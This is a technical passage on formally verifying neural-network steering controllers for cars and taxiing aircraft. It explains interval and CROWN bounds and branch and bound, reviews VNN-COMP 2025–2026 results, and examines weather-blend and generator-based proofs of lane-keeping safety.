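The simplest such set is a box, with one interval per neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights *w*ᵢ and constant *b*, and its inputs lie in the intervals [*l*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ]. Its weighted sum is smallest when each positive weight meets the lower end of its interval and each negative weight meets the upper end:

lowest sum = *b* + Σ (over *w*ᵢ > 0) *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ (over *w*ᵢ < 0) *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

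Swapping the ends gives the highest sum. ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero, and the next layer starts from the resulting intervals.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + 2 ReLU(−*x*).

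Suppose the output is a steering angle in degrees, *x* can vary from −1 to 1, and the angle must stay within 2.5° of *f*(0) = 0°.

1. The two weighted sums, *x* and −*x*, both lie in [−1, 1].
2. After ReLU, both neurons lie in [0, 1].
3. The output therefore lies in [0 + 2 · 0, 1 + 2 · 1] = [0, 3].

The true range is [0, 2], because the network outputs 1° at *x* = 1 and 2° at *x* = −1. The computed range is valid but too wide, because it includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. Since 3° is outside the tolerance, the verifier has to return "unknown" for a safe network.

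Interval arithmetic ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other at every layer, so the excess width tends to grow with depth. But it is fast, since one pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, whether one pixel value varies or all 97,200 do. The covering condition that is such a problem for DLV also holds automatically, because each neuron's interval contains every value the neuron can take.

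### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps more of the connections by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. Some ReLUs need no approximation, because their weighted sum stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the region. These neurons are stable. For an unstable neuron, whose sum *z* ranges from a negative *l* to a positive *u*, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

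α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1 for both neurons, so the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Substituting it for both gives

*f*(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + 2 · (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5*x*.

This is largest at *x* = −1, where it equals 2. The terms in *x* partly cancel before any numbers go in, so the bound no longer allows for the impossible combination. The verifier can now prove that the command stays within 2.5°.

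The lower bound depends on the slopes. With α = 1 for both neurons, it is *x* − 2*x* = −*x*, which falls to −1. With α = 0, it is 0, which is exact. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to make the bounds as tight as possible. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens the bounds on the hidden layers as well as the output in this way, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

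Cancellation matters even more when large weights have opposing effects. For the earlier network ReLU(100*x*) − ReLU(90*x*) with *x* between 0 and 1, intervals give a range of −90 to 100. Both neurons are stable, so linear bounds reduce the network to 10*x* and give the exact range, 0 to 10. A Lipschitz constant also bounds the output, but it replaces the whole network with one worst-case slope.

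### Splitting the problem

Linear bounds can still be too loose. The network with the hidden peak is a good test, because a search of its two ends missed a counterexample for a tolerance of 5° around 0°.

| Method | Range of the output |
|---|---|
| Search of the two ends | 2° to 3° |
| Intervals | −24° to 29° |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −4.25° to 15.5° |
| Linear bounds after splitting at *x* = 0.5 | 2° to 9° |
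| True range | 2° to 9° |

The search underestimates the range, while the bounds overestimate it. Splitting the input range in half closes this gap because only one of the four neurons is unstable in each half. The upper bound is 2 + 14*x* in the left half and 15 − 12*x* in the right, and both reach 9° at *x* = 0.5. Running the network at that input confirms the counterexample. If the tolerance were 10°, the same bounds would prove that the network stays within it.

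Splitting repeatedly until the bounds settle every part is called branch and bound. ABONN, the verifier that uses Monte Carlo tree search, works this way.

A program can split a problem by dividing the range of an input or by separating the two cases of an unstable neuron, which makes the neuron's ReLU exactly linear in each part. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving each of 97,200 pixel ranges once would produce 2⁹⁷²⁰⁰ parts. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA-List, splits inputs for smaller problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

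The verifier must also use the condition that defines each part. In the part where *z* ≥ 0, adding β*z* to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is never negative. For inputs outside this part, where *z* < 0, a positive β lowers the bound, which stops those inputs from determining the result. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to this technique.

Once every neuron in a part is stable, the problem there is linear and the verifier can solve it exactly. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore complete in principle, apart from rounding error, but in the worst case the number of parts doubles with each unstable neuron.

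How a network is written can also affect how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, turns a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. A search that only runs the network gets the same outputs from both versions, but a verifier's bounds can be much looser for the new one.

### Why a steering angle suits the method

A classifier with 1,000 classes is robust only if the winning class beats 999 rivals everywhere in the region. A steering tolerance needs just two inequalities on one number:

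*f*(*z*) ≤ *r* + τ and *f*(*z*) ≥ *r* − τ.

Many verification methods suit this form best. Elboher and colleagues assume a single output that must not exceed a constant, and note that adding a few neurons can convert more complicated properties to this form. Their method merges neurons to build a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network stays below the limit, so does the original. If it doesn't, the program handles spurious counterexamples much as Pulina and Tacchella's did for the robot arm, but refines the network by splitting merged neurons. A steering tolerance would need one such check for *f* and one for −*f*.

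The verifier doesn't need to know the tolerance in advance either. If it computes the range [*l*, *u*], it has proved every tolerance of at least

max(*u* − *r*, *r* − *l*).

A search gives a lower limit on the largest possible deviation, namely the largest one it finds. For the hidden-peak network with *r* = 0°, searching the two ends rules out tolerances below 3°, and the linear bounds prove that the network stays within tolerances of 15.5° or more. Deciding the tolerances in between would take a better search or tighter bounds.

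The reference can even change with the input. LinearizeNN, a benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition, concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its output must stay near a linear formula:

*Ax* + *b* + *U*_low ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *U*_high.

The competition's file format could not express limits that depend on the input, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network and a linear layer that evaluates the formula. With these additions, the property refers only to the network's outputs.

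The two approaches fail differently: loose bounds produce "unknown", whereas a sparse search can produce a false "safe".

### Driving networks and changed pixels

Bukhari and colleagues encountered this looseness with their robot car in 2024. Their network takes 112 × 112 pixel greyscale images and has 234,136 parameters, a number they kept small to make verification practical. They trained one version normally and another with an added penalty for breaking the robustness property. They then used the tool NNV to bound both coordinates of the track's centre for one image while every pixel varied.

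| Change allowed in each normalised pixel | Normal training: horizontal, vertical | Training with the penalty: horizontal, vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9–107, 19–97 | 8–107, 15–97 |
| 0.01 | 1–112, 1–112 | 1–112, 1–112 |

With changes of 0.01, the bounds allow the track's centre to be anywhere in the image. With changes of 0.001, the horizontal range is still 98 pixels wide, so the bounds can't prove any tolerance below 49 pixels, almost half the image. If the normalised values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, less than an 8-bit camera can record. Bukhari and colleagues specified no numerical tolerance and did not prove either network robust.

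They interpret the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to changes in the input, but loose arithmetic would produce wide bounds even for a network that hardly reacts at all. Their other results suggest that looseness is at least part of the explanation. Training with the penalty greatly increased how often the network satisfied the property on adversarial examples but did not narrow the computed ranges. A search for the most extreme outputs would have shown how much of the 98 pixels the network can reach.

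One way to avoid the accumulated looseness is to start near the output. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) did this for an Audi network that computes a vehicle's next waypoint and orientation. Such networks can have millions of neurons, and a condition on the scene is hard to express as limits on pixels. The method therefore trains a component, attached to layers close to the output, to recognise whether the input has a given property. It combines this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a proof about one part of a system rests on an assumption about the rest. This leaves fewer layers to bound, but the proof applies to the car's behaviour only if real images produce activations that satisfy the assumption. DLV's searches in hidden layers have the same limitation.

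Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) examines imperceptible changes to the images and obtains probabilistic guarantees on the networks' behaviour. Such a guarantee limits how often bad commands occur but does not rule them out. In the simplest version, a tester draws *n* random images from the region. If all of them give acceptable commands, the tester can be 95% confident that images giving bad commands make up less than about 3/*n* of the region. With 3,000 images, the limit is about 0.1%, whatever the size of the network.

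The value of that limit depends on how the tester draws the images. Suppose each of 12,544 pixels has an equal influence on the command, and random noise changes every pixel independently by up to some small amount. Most of the effects cancel. The worst case, where every pixel pushes the command the same way, is about 194 standard deviations from the average, so random sampling would never come near it. Random sampling is acceptable for camera noise, which is also random, but it doesn't protect against an attacker or against glare that changes many pixels together.

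### Results from the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, compares verifiers each year on common problems and rented hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended one. In 2026 there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Each instance in a benchmark consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

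SobolBox, a point-search tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, did compete. It spreads points evenly through the input region, then uses optimisation to look for more extreme outputs near the best points. If the outputs it finds stay within the limits, it can report that the property holds. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox searches inputs, and none of the 13 tools searches hidden layers point by point as DLV does.

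SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen University, is a useful comparison because it uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. The table shows six benchmarks with numeric outputs. The first number in each result is how many "safe" verdicts the competition accepted, and the second is how many counterexamples. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark and output | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
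|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN, taxiing command | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 + 1 | 14 + 1 | 59 + 1 |
| cGAN, distance to a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 + 12 | – | 9 + 10, 2 penalties |
| Collins RUL CNN, remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 + 17 | – | 1 + 17 |
| ml4acopf, violation of power-grid limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 + 6 | 17 + 0 | 0 + 3 |
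| NN4Sys, predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 + 0 | 26 + 0 | – |
| TLLVerifyBench, randomly generated functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 + 12 | – | 20 + 12 |

α,β-CROWN settled 436 of these 438 instances, so current verifiers handle numeric outputs well. LinearizeNN shows how much splitting contributes. Without it, SuperSimple proved 14 of the 59 safe instances, while eight other verifiers proved all of them.

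SobolBox did well with two to five inputs, where its points can cover the region densely. But judging by the scores, both of its penalties on cGAN were for instances where other tools had valid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues don't state what SobolBox answered in those cases, but it probably reported "safe" incorrectly. It settled a much smaller share of instances with more inputs. It still found all 17 counterexamples for the aircraft part, but reported only one of the 45 safe instances as safe. In a text-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, it found 203 of 662 counterexamples.

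None of this work has yet verified a camera-based steering network against arbitrary pixel changes. The numeric networks in the table have at most 800 inputs, while SDLV's steering network has 97,200. LinearizeNN involves images, but an image generator in front of the controller produces them from four numbers. The parameter counts can also be misleading, because many weights in the largest TLLVerifyBench networks are zero.

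Image classifiers are the closest substitute. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on VGG16, the 138-million-parameter network that DLV searched in part. These instances ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. On a benchmark of networks trained to be robust and verifiable, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 instances. Such training also lowers accuracy. The networks for small colour photographs classified about 84% correctly when trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and about 57% when trained for up to 8/255. A steering network trained in the same way might be easier to verify but drive less precisely.

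### How far to trust a "safe" verdict

A program that implements a sound method can still have errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN received one.

The competition can also miss false proofs, because it accepts a "safe" verdict unless some tool produces a counterexample. One benchmark used small vision transformers, a different kind of image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 instances safe, while ACT reported all 200 safe. ACT may be right, but the benchmark was poorly suited to exposing a mistake because its proposers had removed most images with counterexamples in advance. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check. "Safe" verdicts could then be checked, as counterexamples already can be.

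Rounding can also cause a subtler problem, where one instance counts as both safe and unsafe. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN earned credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and another verifier, Vibecheck, each earned credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance counted as both, and no tool received a penalty. The rules allow this because a counterexample that breaks the output limit only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 earns full points but does not refute another tool's proof. For a steering angle, a difference that small should not matter, and a slightly stricter tolerance would remove the ambiguity.

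### Searching before proving

Most current verifiers still look for counterexamples, usually before they attempt a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most worsens the result, then returns any pixel that has left the region to its edge. A steering network needs two such searches, one towards the left limit and one towards the right.

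SuperSimple runs PGD first and computes bounds only if PGD finds nothing. NNV tests a fixed number of simulated inputs, then tries increasingly precise and computationally intensive bounds. Agate, an early-stage verifier, runs its attack and its proof attempt in parallel.

This order makes sense because a counterexample is often much easier to find than a proof. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Each tool found 662 of its counterexamples in the text-classification benchmark. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 66% as many counterexamples and 24% as many proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so its simpler method does not explain the whole difference.

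The same pattern is clearer on ReluSplitter's equivalent networks, where SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but proved only 28 of the 96 safe instances.

SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, instead contains counterexamples deliberately made hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and SuperSimple found none. Missing them did not in itself lead SuperSimple to a false verdict, because it reports "safe" only when its bounds prove the property and "unknown" otherwise.

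DLV's search could replace PGD in such a verifier. If the search found a bad command and confirmed it on a real image, the verifier would stop early. Otherwise, the verifier would compute bounds, so shortcuts in the search, such as following a single path or treating features separately, could no longer produce a false "safe".

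## From a verdict on one image to a safe drive

A proof that a steering network stays within tolerance on every image in a region does not show that the car is safe. The region may omit images that a camera produces in bad conditions, and a car can leave its lane even if each command is within tolerance.

Most of the regions described so far are boxes in which each pixel or neuron varies independently by a small amount. Fog and darkness change nearly all pixels together, and by a large amount. A box wide enough to contain a picture of the road at night would also contain pictures with randomly scattered bright and dark pixels, which no camera would take, and the verifier would have to prove the command safe for those too.

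Checking each command separately ignores feedback. Each command moves the car, which changes the next image, so small errors in the same direction add up. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) took three steering networks from Udacity's competition and compared each one's average error on recorded image sequences with how it drove a simulated car. Large average errors always went with serious departures from the lane, but many departures occurred in scenarios where the error on recorded images was small. They also looked for conditions in which recorded images could replace the simulated drive, but found none where the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. A small error on recorded images is therefore only weak evidence that a network will drive safely.

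### One dial for fog, night and low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, addressed both problems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road they trained two networks, one on clear images only (clear-trained) and one on clear, fog, night and low-sun images (mixed-trained). The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each learned to imitate a larger network of NVIDIA's type, because bounding a large network takes too much computation. The networks only steer, and a separate controller holds the speed at 20 miles per hour.

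At each position along the road, the simulator renders a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position. The region is the straight line between them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_degraded − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

The number *s* sets the strength of the disturbance. All the pixels change together, so the region has one dimension although the image has thousands of values. The images at both ends come from the simulated camera. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a formula that reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's images than to the rendered ones. They also rejected a collection of real photographs because its clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed as well as the weather.

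The images between the two ends are less realistic. Suppose full fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 1% of the light from a distant car. Fog half as dense would let through about 95% and 10%, but the blend at *s* = 0.5 keeps 95% and about 50%, so the distant car is far too visible. Similarly, CARLA switches the headlights on at night, so the blend halfway between day and night shows them at half strength, whereas real headlights are either on or off. A proof for every *s* covers all the blends, but these only approximate the full range of fog densities.

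### From lane width to a steering limit

The tolerance in this work comes from the geometry of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side. Ghalan and colleagues then calculate how large a steady steering error Δδ can be before the car uses up this margin.

1. At speed *v*, with a distance *L* between the axles, the error turns the car away from its course at a rate of about *v*Δδ/*L*, with Δδ in radians. After *t* seconds, its direction is wrong by *v*Δδ*t*/*L*.
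2. The car therefore drifts sideways at *v* times this angle, or *v*²Δδ*t*/*L*.
3. Adding up the drift over *T* seconds gives a sideways distance of *v*²*T*²Δδ/(2*L*).

Setting this distance equal to the margin gives

Δδ = 2*L* × 0.668 / (*v*²*T*²).

With *v* = 8.94 metres per second, *L* = 3.005 metres and *T* = 1.85 seconds, the limit is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84°. The network outputs steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the limit on that scale is 0.0120.

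This limit is much stricter than the tolerances used for single images. By the same formula, a steady error of 6°, which Wu and colleagues thought very likely to cause an accident, would take this car out of its lane in 0.7 seconds. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 40 miles per hour, with everything else unchanged, it would be 0.21°.

*T* stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Unlike lane width, speed and wheelbase, it is not a measurement. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering errors at which highway laps began to fail, so the agreement between the limit and the highway drives is partly built in. They reused the same value on the arterial, so the drives there are a better test of the limit.

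They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of *T* whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. This range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for human drivers. Some arterial results are more sensitive to *T*. With *T* = 1.5 seconds, the limit would be 52% higher, and the worst steering errors they found for the mixed-trained network in fog and at night would fall within it.

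### Agreement with the drives

To compare a network with the limit, Ghalan and colleagues use CROWN, the bound propagation method, to calculate how far the command can move from the network's own command on the clear image. They divide the range of *s* into 16 parts and bound each part separately. Then they average the deviations over the whole lap. The network is certified for a condition if

|(1/*P*) Σₚ (*f*(*x*ₚ(*s*ₚ)) − *f*(*x*ₚ(0)))| ≤ 0.0120

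for every choice of the strengths *s*₁, …, *s*_P at the *P* positions. In the clear condition the deviation is zero by definition, which leaves 12 informative cases. The distances in the table show how far the car strayed from the lane centre at worst, compared with the margin of 0.67 metres.

| Network and condition | Highway drive | Highway bound | Arterial drive | Arterial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
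| Clear-trained, fog | 0.40 m | Certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Clear-trained, night | Left the lane | Not certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Clear-trained, low sun | Left the lane | Not certified | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained, fog | 0.11 m | Certified | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained, night | 0.26 m | Certified | 0.30 m | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained, low sun | 0.16 m | Certified | 0.67 m | Certified |

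The bound and the drive agree in 10 of the 12 cases, and in the other two the bound was conservative. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't involve driving the car. The results for the mixed-trained network on the arterial are less reassuring. The bound certified the one condition in which the car used its entire margin, but did not certify the night condition, in which the car drove best.

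Ghalan and colleagues attribute the refusals to the size of the region. No single strength of fog or darkness pushes this network's average past the limit, but the region also allows the strength to change from one position to the next. By choosing each position's strength to push the steering the same way, they found combinations that reach 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so the refusals are not a result of loose bounds. The region is too large, however, because it includes fog that thickens and thins every 14 metres in whichever way most misleads the network, and real fog does not do this.

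The program could use the same calculations to check whether any constant strength breaks the limit, which is a more realistic question. For each of the 16 parts of the range, the program would average that part's bounds over all positions, then take the worst of the 16 averages. This needs no additional bounds and could certify the two refused cases if the bounds are tight enough.

### Failures between the test conditions

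On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average deviation at full strength is only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check of the two rendered conditions would have passed both. At the worst constant strengths, which are intermediate, the average reaches 1.01 times the limit in fog (*s* = 0.41) and 1.87 times the limit in low sun (*s* = 0.60). The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

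That conclusion does not follow, because the laps used the full-strength conditions, and a weakness at *s* = 0.41 cannot explain why a car left its lane at *s* = 1. The laps do show that a car can fail when its average deviation is well within the limit. The same seems to have happened in low sun on the highway, where no constant strength exceeded the limit but the car steered by the clear-trained network still left its lane. CROWN's bound on the average deviation is sound, but an average within the limit does not ensure that the car stays in its lane.

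There are at least two likely reasons. The limit is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, while the average covers the whole lap, which on the arterial is 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart, or about three and a half minutes. An error of twice the limit to the left for ten positions, then to the right for ten more, averages zero but would take the car out of its lane on both sides. Ghalan and colleagues also tried using the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drive cleanly. An average over a few seconds would be closer to the derivation than either method.

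The limit also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. The network trained on clear conditions already strayed up to 0.42 metres on the arterial in those conditions, which is 63% of the margin. Measuring deviation from the network's own command, as local robustness does, hides this error.

Ghalan and colleagues predict failures at intermediate disturbance strengths but have not yet tested these predictions by driving. Their bounds do show that the network's steering deviation need not be largest when the disturbance is strongest. Testing only in clear weather and thick fog could therefore miss a larger deviation in thin fog.

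### How much work 10¹³³ combinations would take

With ten strengths at each of the 133 positions, there are 10¹³³ combinations, and Ghalan and colleagues point out that nobody could drive or sample them all. The number is correct, but it makes the bound look more advantageous than it is. The command at each position depends only on the strength there, so the largest possible average is the average of each position's largest deviation. Finding these deviations takes 10 × 133 = 1,330 runs of the network, or about 1.3 seconds at a millisecond each. The same runs give the lowest average.

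These runs test only ten strengths, and bound propagation contributes here by covering the gaps between them. It needs 16 × 133 = 2,128 bounds, which take a few minutes on one graphics processor. Other methods could cover the gaps too, because the blend, like the transformations in VeriVis, depends on a single number. A grid search with a Lipschitz margin would be practical in one dimension. A program could even find the exact extremes, because the output of a ReLU network along a straight line is made up of straight pieces. It would only have to run the network at the two ends and at each strength where a neuron switches on or off.

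### Starting from a late layer

Blending two images works for disturbances that a simulator can switch on and off. It does not help with a requirement such as "when the road bends sharply to the right, never steer sharply to the left". For such requirements, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* relies on the classifier it attaches to Audi's network, the characteriser, which recognises the bend from the activation in a late layer *k*. If *h* is the characteriser and *f*ₖ is the rest of the driving network, the verifier looks for an activation α in a region *A* such that

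*h*(α) = "bends right" and *f*ₖ(α) = a command to the far left.

If there is none, the network is safe for every image whose activation lies in *A*, provided the characteriser recognises every right-hand bend.

The region *A* comes from the training images. The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each neuron, but that usually makes the region too large. Suppose two neurons take the values (1, 1.2) for one training image and (3, 3.1) for another. The region then also contains (1, 3.1), which is unlike anything in the data. Audi's verifier therefore also records the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. In both images the second neuron exceeds the first by 0.1 to 0.2, so this condition excludes (1, 3.1).

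New images may produce activations outside *A*, which the proof does not cover. A monitor must therefore check every activation while the car is driving and raise a warning when one falls outside *A*. This check is easy because the monitor only compares numbers that the network has already computed.

DLV's hidden-layer boxes keep most neurons fixed at their values for one image. Almost any new camera image would change some of those values, so a monitor for DLV's box would raise a warning on nearly every frame. Audi's region, by contrast, lets all the neurons in the layer vary and covers a whole stretch of motorway. Both can contain activations that no image produces. But a proof for DLV's box applies to real images only through the covering condition, whereas the monitor checks each image directly.

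The characteriser is the weaker part. If it fails to recognise some right-hand bends, the proof does not apply to them, so the paper offers only a statistical guarantee when the characteriser can make mistakes. For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because late layers discard information the network does not need for its output. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks (2022)* instead uses a separate network that takes the image itself as input, for example to recognise stop signs. It recommends training this network on different data from the driving network's, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

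Subject to these assumptions, the verifier proved that Audi's network never outputs a command to steer far left when the road bends right. It could not prove that the network never outputs a command to go straight on, which is the more plausible error. A simple check while driving could catch both errors by comparing the characteriser's output with the command. Verification adds the knowledge, before the drive, that the first error will not occur if the assumptions hold.

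### Generating the images from a few numbers

Another way to describe realistic images is to train a second network, a generator, that turns a few numbers into a picture. Joining the generator *g* to the steering network *f* gives a network

*H*(*z*) = *f*(*g*(*z*)),

whose input *z* has only a few dimensions. A verifier can then bound the command over a region of *z*, and every point of that region corresponds to a picture that resembles a road.

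Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for steering in CARLA. They trained one network to compress 80 × 64-pixel greyscale images into eight numbers and another to rebuild the images from those numbers. They grouped the images by steering command, compressed each group, and took the smallest convex region containing a sample of the resulting points. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether every point in the region led to a command in the right range, such as zero or above for the group with positive commands.

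For clean images, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both steering networks, each in less than a second. When the generator also learned to vary the brightness between 80% and 120%, the NVIDIA-style network failed one property. ResNet18, a larger network, passed all five at that level and failed two only when the brightness ranged from 50% to 150%. Working directly on pixels, α,β-CROWN took three to five seconds for the simpler properties. This suggests that the generator's eight inputs are easier to handle than 5,120 pixel inputs, but the two checks cover different sets of images.

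These proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a real image with the generator's copy changes the steering network's command by at most a small amount ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the command. The command for a real image could therefore fall outside the proven range by up to ε, so a property needs a margin of at least ε, but their properties include no margin. They also state that checking the region of eight numbers is equivalent to checking the original images, but they show this only for the generator's copies.

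The grouping can also hide errors. The paper's formula puts an image in the "right" group if the network itself steers right. If the network wrongly steers right on a left-hand bend, the image joins that group and counts in the network's favour. Sorting images by the simulator's own steering commands, which Parameshwaran and Wang recorded, would avoid this problem.

### Proofs about whole trajectories

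A generator can also close the loop between commands and images. If its inputs include the vehicle's position and direction, a program can calculate where each command takes the vehicle and which images it might see next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two extra numbers for other variation, such as which part of a dashed line is in view. It produces an image of 8 × 16 pixels. The proof has four steps:

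1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every setting of the two extra numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find all the cells that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Work backwards from the cells that lie off the runway, marking every cell from which the aircraft might reach one.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. Katz and colleagues proved this for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft with an initial heading error of up to 10° moves close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Their argument is about the aircraft's position, which is what matters for safety, and it uses neither a tolerance for a single command nor a fitted reaction time.

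The remaining weakness is the generator. To test it, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each real training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. The check showed that one generator had failed to learn parts of the centre line. But all the images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, so the check can't show how the network would respond in other weather or at another time of day.

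More recent work applies the same idea to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tightened the bounds by combining several time steps into one large network, but left 38% of the starting states unresolved. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) resolved all 10,000 cells of the same problem in 1,043 GPU hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision from each of the other 3,464.

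This complete result uses a generator that reproduces the scene poorly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, its images score 0.449. Akinwande and colleagues built better generators, including one for colour images that scores 0.823, but they have so far settled just over 80% of the cells with it. They acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that images from any of these generators match the camera's.

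Researchers also disagree about whether a generator should have extra inputs for variation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them, because inputs without a physical meaning force the verifier to consider images that the camera never produces. Its generator gives one image for each state, which makes the bounds much tighter. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator has no variation to verify. They keep a few inputs but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. Their choice is better for a car that drives outdoors, since a proof with one image per state covers only one kind of weather.

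Geng and colleagues also measure the most important error, the difference between the controller's commands on real and generated images. In their braking problem it averages 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a verifier had a guaranteed maximum for this error, it could widen every range of commands by that amount, and the proof would hold for the real camera. An average over test images doesn't guarantee a maximum, and finding one would require a proof about the camera itself.

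Steering is harder still, because the images depend on the shape of the road as well as on the car's position and direction. *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024) applies a generator to lane following in CARLA and reports that the method can verify safety properties in various driving scenarios. Each additional number that describes the road or the weather multiplies the number of cells, so the total grows exponentially, as it does in a grid search.
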